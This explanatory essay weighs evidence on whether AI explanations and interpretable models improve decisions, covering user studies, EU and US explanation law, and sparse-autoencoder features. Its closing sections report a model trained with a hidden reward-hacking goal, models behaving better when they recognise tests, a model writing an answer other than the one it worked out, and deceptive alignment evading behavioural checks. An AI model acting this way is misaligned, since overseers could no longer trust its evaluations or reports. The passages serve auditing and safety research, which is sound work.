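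Vaccaro and colleagues call the result on explanations exploratory. They compared many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers. Even if the result is right, a gain over people alone does not show that explanations helped anyone recognise bad advice.

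### Better judgement or more acceptance?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. The AI in those studies was usually much better than the people, and it would have done better still without them. Their examples include the following:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
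|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

If the AI is much better than the person, anything that makes the person accept more of its advice will raise accuracy. Suppose an explanation leads a doctor to accept 90% of the AI's right answers instead of 80%, and 60% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. The doctor has become worse at recognising wrong answers. If the AI is right about 870 of 1,000 patients, the number of right decisions still rises from 774 to 835. If the AI is right about only 650, the number falls from 730 to 725.

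Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone in the AI conditions saw the AI's recommendation, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave written arguments for the logic questions. Some came from the AI and others from human experts.

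People and AI together beat both people alone and AI alone on every task, but explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only how confident the AI was. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. An adaptive version, which also gave reasons for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure, did not significantly help either.

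Guo and colleagues reanalysed the two review tasks and found that each kind of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points on average. Explanations written by experts had an effect of about zero, so the poor quality of automatic explanations cannot be the only problem.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 points. Highlighting random words, which gives no information about the AI's reasoning, raised it by 7 points, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. I think the most likely explanation is that highlights of any kind made people more willing to accept the AI's advice, which was usually better than their own judgement.

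### What an explanation can add

Guo and colleagues also show mathematically that an explanation adds nothing for someone who has the model's inputs and prediction and makes perfect use of them. A program computes the explanation from these, so the explanation contains no new information. Real doctors do not use information perfectly, so an explanation might help a doctor by, for example, drawing her attention to a kidney test she had overlooked on the fourth page of a record.

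Explanations therefore have more to offer on tasks where people miss a lot of the available information. For the beer and book reviews, most explanations contained almost nothing useful beyond what people's judgements already reflected. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations to find out how much information they miss, then choosing explanations that could supply it. A hospital could do this cheaply with old records before it pays for an explanation system.

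### A readable model and an apartment with three bathrooms

Post-hoc explanations may fail because they are incomplete or unfaithful, but a readable model avoids both problems. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps people. In four experiments, 3,800 participants predicted the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula.

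In the first experiment, the formula used either two variables or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw only its prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the two formulas gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. Participants first guessed what the formula would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally estimated the price themselves.

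People who saw the two-variable formula were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-variable black box. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model's predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom however many bedrooms there were, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The researchers found the same effect in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

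In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. This suggested that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. A hospital that adopts a readable model could ask doctors for their own judgement first and flag unusual patients.

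The participants were online workers who saw each apartment briefly, whereas doctors who use the same score card every day might learn its weaknesses. The researchers, who had more time, knew which apartments the formula would get wrong because they could read its coefficient for bathrooms. Readability may therefore be more useful to people who check a model before its release than to people who use it under time pressure.

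### Are interpretable models easier to understand?

The eight-variable formula was also an interpretable type of model, since anyone shown its coefficients could add up the terms, but it was still hard to use. People who saw all eight coefficients were worse at guessing its predictions than people who saw none.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *It's Just Not That Simple*, using two real public-policy problems. They tested whether people could predict each model's output and identify its key variable, and also asked people how well they thought they understood the model.

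Bell and colleagues suggest two reasons why black boxes could be as explainable to people as interpretable models. Interpretable models have their own weaknesses as explanations, and extra information about a model may confuse people. The eight-variable formula is a good example of the second reason.

This is evidence against assuming that hospital staff will understand a model just because it is a decision tree or a regression. It is weaker evidence that black boxes are just as good in other respects. Someone can learn to predict a network's output in ordinary cases without knowing what it will output for an unusual patient. A regulator can check every rule in a short decision tree, even if the average person remembers little of it.

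### Professional analysts

Most of these experiments used members of the public, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) included professional fraud analysts among its 37 participants. Together, the participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, including real financial transactions, credit applications and maternal health records. They saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of how much each variable had contributed to it. The charts came from eight versions of the Shapley method, the basis of SHAP. The versions differ in what they assume when a variable is missing.

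None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy or saved time on the slowest cases. Three of them clearly increased confidence, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. However, accuracy did not clearly fall either, so their results do not show that the extra confidence caused mistakes. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. With the version that had the best result, the odds of a correct decision were 19% higher than without an explanation, with a standard error of 23 points.

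The researchers also checked whether common automatic tests predict what people find useful. One such test measures faithfulness by removing the variables that an explanation ranks highest and tracking how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Better scores on these tests did not correlate with higher ratings for clarity or confidence. A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors will find the explanation with the best faithfulness score clearer.

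### Showing when the AI is unsure

Information simpler than an explanation can sometimes help. In an experiment in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people without AI help classified 78.0% of cases correctly. People who saw only the AI's decisions got 79.0% right, which was not significantly better, and people who also saw a statement about its confidence got 82.5% right. Knowing the AI's confidence helps people see which answers to check, while an explanation of a single answer may make it look convincing even when it is wrong.

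Language models can now write fluent arguments for almost any answer, which could make that problem worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared neutral explanations with ones designed to persuade. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with two of the persuasive kinds. This analysis was exploratory, but it is another reason to test explanations on cases where the AI is wrong.

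### What people say they want

People may want an explanation even if it does not improve the decision. A rejected job applicant, for example, may want to know what to change before applying again. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public, to vote between AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. The jurors favoured accuracy in the two healthcare scenarios but gave explainability equal or greater weight in the two scenarios outside healthcare.

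The juries' votes are evidence of what informed members of the public would choose if they faced a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but the scenarios assumed that the trade-off exists. A patient who prefers an accurate black box to a less accurate score card has no reason to prefer it to an equally accurate score card.

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people who work in finance, including executives, developers and regulators. The interviewees treated accuracy and regulatory compliance as requirements for any system, however transparent. Cost and speed then determined whether a system was practical. Ease of understanding affected whether staff would trust and use a system, and whether they could defend its decisions.

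If these interviewees are typical, a bank would not accept a large loss of accuracy in return for readability, but it might well choose the more readable of two systems that both met its standards. Ease of understanding could also affect results by making people more likely to use a system, even if explanations do not improve accuracy once people are using it. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and what people say in an interview may differ from what they buy.

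### Have people tested SAE features?

No published study seems to have measured whether features from a sparse autoencoder improve the decisions of the people who would rely on them. Two studies come close.

In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read automatic descriptions of SAE features from a medical search system and judged, for 30 passages, whether a given feature would be active. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 and had an AUC of 0.92, so the descriptions made sense to people who knew the subject. But the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result for a typical feature might be much worse. They also did not test whether seeing the features helps doctors find better documents or notice bad search results.

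Guo and colleagues tested whether SAE features improve a decision. They trained one language model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human auditor. It saw a text given to one of the two trained models, along with the one to five most important SAE features for that text, and judged whether that model's training data had included toxic comments. Showing only the most important feature made no difference to accuracy, while showing five raised it by 4 percentage points. An ideal auditor would have done much better, and could have got nearly all the useful information from the first three features.

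A trial with doctors would need to include cases where the model is wrong, and compare showing doctors the features with simply telling them the model's confidence. It would also need to limit how many features the doctors see. In the apartment experiments, showing people two coefficients was enough to make them overlook a third bathroom, and a language model can have hundreds of features active for a single word.

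## Legal requirements and reported cases in high-stakes settings

A borrower refused a loan may be entitled to an explanation even if it would not have changed the decision. A law could go further and require an interpretable model, and organisations would then have to accept any resulting loss of accuracy. If a law required only the reasons for an individual decision, or only information about the system, organisations could still use a black-box model.

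### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines through two annexes. Annex III lists uses, including recruitment, law enforcement and credit assessment. Annex I covers AI in products regulated by the laws it lists, such as those on medical devices. A bank's credit model would fall under Annex III, and the hospital's warning tool would probably fall under Annex I.

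Article 13 applies to both groups. It requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately (activeMind.legal, *Article 13*). Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as the hospital. They must also receive clear and complete instructions that state how accurate the system is.

The article does not name any type of model or specify what a doctor needs to interpret a predicted risk of 40%. She might only need to know that about 40 in 100 patients with that score deteriorate, which the maker of a well-tested network could tell her. Or she might need to know which measurements raised the score.

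Article 86 covers individual decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system and that have legal or similarly significant effects (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). A person who considers that such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The text does not require the deployer to explain the model's computation, so a bank might reply that a model scored the application, an employee reviewed the score, and the bank refused because of low income and two missed payments.

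BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right to explanation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. "Your credit profile was insufficient" would not meet that standard, because the applicant could not tell what to dispute.

The right under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient could not invoke it if the hospital's tool were high-risk only as a medical device. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that the right's practical effect may therefore be limited, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains an equivalent right.

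Neither article has much practical force yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices are still Annex I systems.

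The regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. In slides on its original proposal, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission explained that Article 86 may formally apply but has no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk. The same reasoning fits the adopted text, so a refused borrower will probably have to wait until December 2027 to use the right under Article 86.

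Under the amended Act, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private bank that keeps an unchanged credit model from 2026 might therefore never have to give customers an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR could still require one.

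### Credit refusals and medical devices

In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) note that American banks must give the "principal reasons" for refusing a loan, whether or not an algorithm was involved. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these reasons to be specific, so a bank cannot just write that the applicant's score was too low. The regulation's official commentary says the bank may not leave out a principal reason, but that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The bank does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

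The commentary also suggests that the bank can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, then reporting the factors with the largest shortfalls. With a generalised additive model, this takes one subtraction per curve. A bank that cannot work out what its model relied on cannot comply with Regulation B, although the regulation does not prohibit black-box models.

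The GDPR also gives people a right to information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data was actually used, and that a complex formula was not enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

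In their guidance, medical device regulators mostly ask for information about the system. In 2024 the American, Canadian and British regulators published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. They recommend telling users about a device's intended purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available", which allows for devices whose logic nobody can state.

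One American statute comes closer to rewarding readability. It exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A printed score card could meet this condition more easily than a neural network. But the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, and a company can still sell a black box if it goes through the normal process for devices.

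### Could SAE features be the stated reasons?

Suppose a bank has a language model read an applicant's statements and letters. A final linear layer turns the model's last activation into a score, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below zero. An SAE describes the activation of one refused applicant as follows:

| Part of the activation | Strength | Weight in the score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
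| Constant | – | – | +1.0 |
| "Table of figures" | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Regular salary" | 3.0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| "Missed payment" | 2.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| "Recent change of address" | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Part the features do not capture | – | – | −0.8 |
| Total | | | −0.7 |

A list of the most active features would start with "table of figures", which had no effect, and "regular salary", which helped her. The bank would instead have to rank the features by their contribution, which would give the missed payment and the change of address as the two reasons.

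Even that notice might break the American rule. The part that the features do not capture lowered her score by 0.8 points, more than the change of address did. Without that part, she would have scored +0.1 and received the loan. If it contained a principal reason for the refusal, the notice omits that reason, and the bank cannot tell her what it was.

The labels could also be wrong. A feature called "missed payment" might respond to any late event, including a missed delivery. Staff could check by finding the passage that activated the feature and comparing it with her payment record. They could then give her the date of the missed payment instead of the feature's name, so that she could dispute the date if it was wrong.

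For the European court's test, the bank could remove the missed payment from her statement, rerun the model and report whether she would have qualified. This requires no SAE. In the table, her score without that contribution would be +0.5, but the rerun is better evidence because editing the statement may change many features at once, and the rerun includes all of those changes.

A raw list of active features would therefore be a poor statement of reasons under either legal system. Features could help staff decide which passages to test, and might show that the model had responded to something it should not use, such as a foreign name. If the bank's data are an ordinary table of incomes and debts, an additive model is simpler, because the contributions of the individual inputs add up to the whole score.

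### The social cost of explanation duties

Beaudouin and colleagues argue that the law should require explanations only where their benefits to society exceed their costs. They list seven kinds of cost: design work, lost accuracy, stored records, exposed trade secrets, conflicts with other policies, less freedom in future decisions, and slower innovation. Only lost accuracy is a cost in predictive performance. Most of the others could arise even if a readable model predicted perfectly. For example, if an airport gate deletes a traveller's face data to protect her privacy, the operator cannot later explain why the gate rejected her, and a bank that publishes its rules for detecting fraud helps criminals avoid them.

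Their main example of lost accuracy is money laundering. They cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1% to 2% of global GDP and that authorities seize less than 1% of this money. If global GDP is $100 trillion, criminals move $1 trillion to $2 trillion a year, and seizing another 0.1% of it would recover $1 billion to $2 billion. Banks have cited explainability as one reason for not using better detection systems, so a strict explainability requirement could be expensive.

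The figures show that a small gain in detection would be valuable, but they don't show that black boxes would provide it. The report about banks' reasons came from a financial industry association. In most comparisons on tabular data, the performance gap between the best readable and unreadable models was small. A bank could measure this gap on its own past cases before asking for an exemption. It could also let a black box choose which transfers to investigate, and require human investigators to document the evidence before anyone freezes an account.

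Beaudouin and colleagues accept explanation duties in general but propose that the required detail rise with the possible harm, from a light explanation for a television recommendation to a full investigation after a fatal accident.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known case for readable models in medicine is *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana and colleagues (2015). It begins with a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

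Pneumonia patients with asthma really did have a lower risk of dying than other patients, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. Using this pattern to decide whom to send home would have deprived them of that care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They decided against using the networks on patients because the networks might also have learned other harmful patterns that nobody had noticed.

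In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms on records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests, so readability did not reduce performance in this comparison. Its plots showed the asthma effect again, along with similar effects for chest pain and heart disease. Doctors could remove or redraw a misleading curve without retraining the model.

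The case is strong evidence that readable models can expose dangerous patterns, although the study used old records rather than a system in use. Recognizing the problem still required knowing how hospitals treat asthma, and a reader without that knowledge might have accepted the curve as a medical discovery.

### SAE tools in medicine and banking

The closest equivalent for extracted features comes from radiology. In 2025 Bouzid and colleagues trained an SAE on MAIRA-2, a Microsoft research model that writes chest X-ray reports. Automatically generated descriptions of the features covered pacemakers, tubes, fluid around the lungs and changes since an earlier scan. Strengthening or weakening features sometimes changed the reports as intended, but the researchers described the results as mixed.

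This shows that an SAE can find features with plausible medical meanings in a specialised model. The study did not involve patients' care or test whether the features helped radiologists catch mistakes. Unlike the asthma curve, a pacemaker feature does not by itself show how a pacemaker affects what the model writes.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, a tool from the bank Capital One, in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. It helps developers inspect models that sort text into categories, and it links features to a model's errors. They demonstrated it on a public model that labels news articles as world, sports, business or science and technology. Their sparse autoencoder had 6,144 features, of which eight could be active for each token.

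Nobody could read thousands of features one by one, so the tool ranks them. A user might ask which features are associated with science articles that the model mislabels as business. For each feature, the tool calculates the share of articles activating it that have this error. If 200 articles activate a feature and 30 of them are science articles mislabelled as business, the feature scores 15%. A feature that is active in only two articles, one of them mislabelled in this way, scores 50% and ranks higher, so the user also needs to check the tool's display of how often each feature is active.

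The ranking doesn't account for how strongly a feature is active. One feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict in general, but the tool counts both kinds of article equally. Kerrigan and colleagues also warn that the scores are correlations, so a feature may be common in misclassified articles without having caused the mistakes.

Five doctoral students who already knew about SAEs tried the tool, each exploring the news model for 30 minutes. They found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, but some doubted the quality of the features. The students also could not always tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article's official label was wrong, because the tool showed only short extracts.

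The study did not use a bank's own data or test professional developers, and it reports no use of the tool in banking. It is evidence that features can help experts decide where to look for errors, which is a different task from telling customers why they were refused.

### Auditing language models

Developers of large language models have started to use features in audits, which look for unwanted behaviour before or after a model's release. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal of getting high scores from the reward models that rate answers during training, including by exploiting their flaws. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong.

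Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found the goal using SAE features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find the goal.

The exercise is unusually good evidence because the organisers knew the right answer. It does not show how much the features contributed, since the successful teams also had other tools. It may also have been easier than a real audit, because the teams could search the training data and find documents describing the reward models' flaws. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

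Anthropic has also used features to study models it sells. For the 2025 system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers studied the model's tendency to recognise that it was being tested. They suppressed features related to fake or suspicious situations. In some tests the model then behaved worse, which suggests that its good results had partly depended on recognising the test. A developer who read only the model's answers could easily have missed this.

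Other uses of features are harder to check. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes training episodes in which the model worked out one answer to a mathematics problem but kept writing a different one. In some of these episodes, features that the researchers associated with panic and anxiety were active. The organisers of the hidden-goal exercise could check the teams' answers, but nobody has an independent record of what a language model's "panic" feature represents.

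Independent reviewers are cautious about how mature such methods are. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed technical safeguards ahead of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. They conclude that monitoring, including monitoring of a model's internal computations, can identify and prevent some undesired behaviour but has substantial limitations. They also find important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

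An imperfect method can still be useful as one of several safeguards. If a check of a model's outputs misses 20% of harmful answers and a check of its activations misses 30%, the two together would miss only 6%, provided their mistakes were independent. If the second check misses every harmful answer that the first one misses, it adds nothing. Developers would therefore need to measure how many of the first check's misses the second one catches.

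### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that hospitals should not rely on explanations to justify individual decisions. Like Rudin, they object that a heatmap does not show what the network used in the area it highlights. A doctor may assume that the network used the feature she would have looked for, and trust the network more as a result.

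Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend thorough validation on patients from the hospital where the system was developed and from other hospitals. Medicine already accepts some treatments on this basis. For example, doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials had shown that it was safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues still consider explanations useful for developers and auditors examining how a system behaves in general.

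The pneumonia model is a good counterexample to the part of this argument that relies on past records. The asthma pattern made its predictions more accurate, and would have done the same for test patients at any hospital that also sent people with asthma to intensive care. Validation at ten more hospitals could have made the model look even safer. A trial in which the model's advice changed patients' treatment might have revealed the problem, but only after putting some of them at risk. Someone reading the plots could have found it beforehand.

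The criticism of heatmaps also does not apply directly to readable models, which Rudin wants hospitals to use instead. The user experiments weaken this reply somewhat, because people who could see a simple formula were worse at correcting its obvious mistake. The readers in the pneumonia study were experts who examined the model in advance, the use of explanations that Ghassemi and colleagues accept.

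Another reply is that a refused borrower cannot use a model's validation results to check the decision in her own case. Even if a bank proves that its model predicts repayment correctly for 95% of applicants, she cannot tell whether she is among the other 5%, or whether the bank confused her with somebody else of the same name. If the bank tells her that she missed a payment in March, she can check whether she did.

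Validation has a further weakness for language models. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is milder but points to the same problem. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, which a drug in a clinical trial cannot do.
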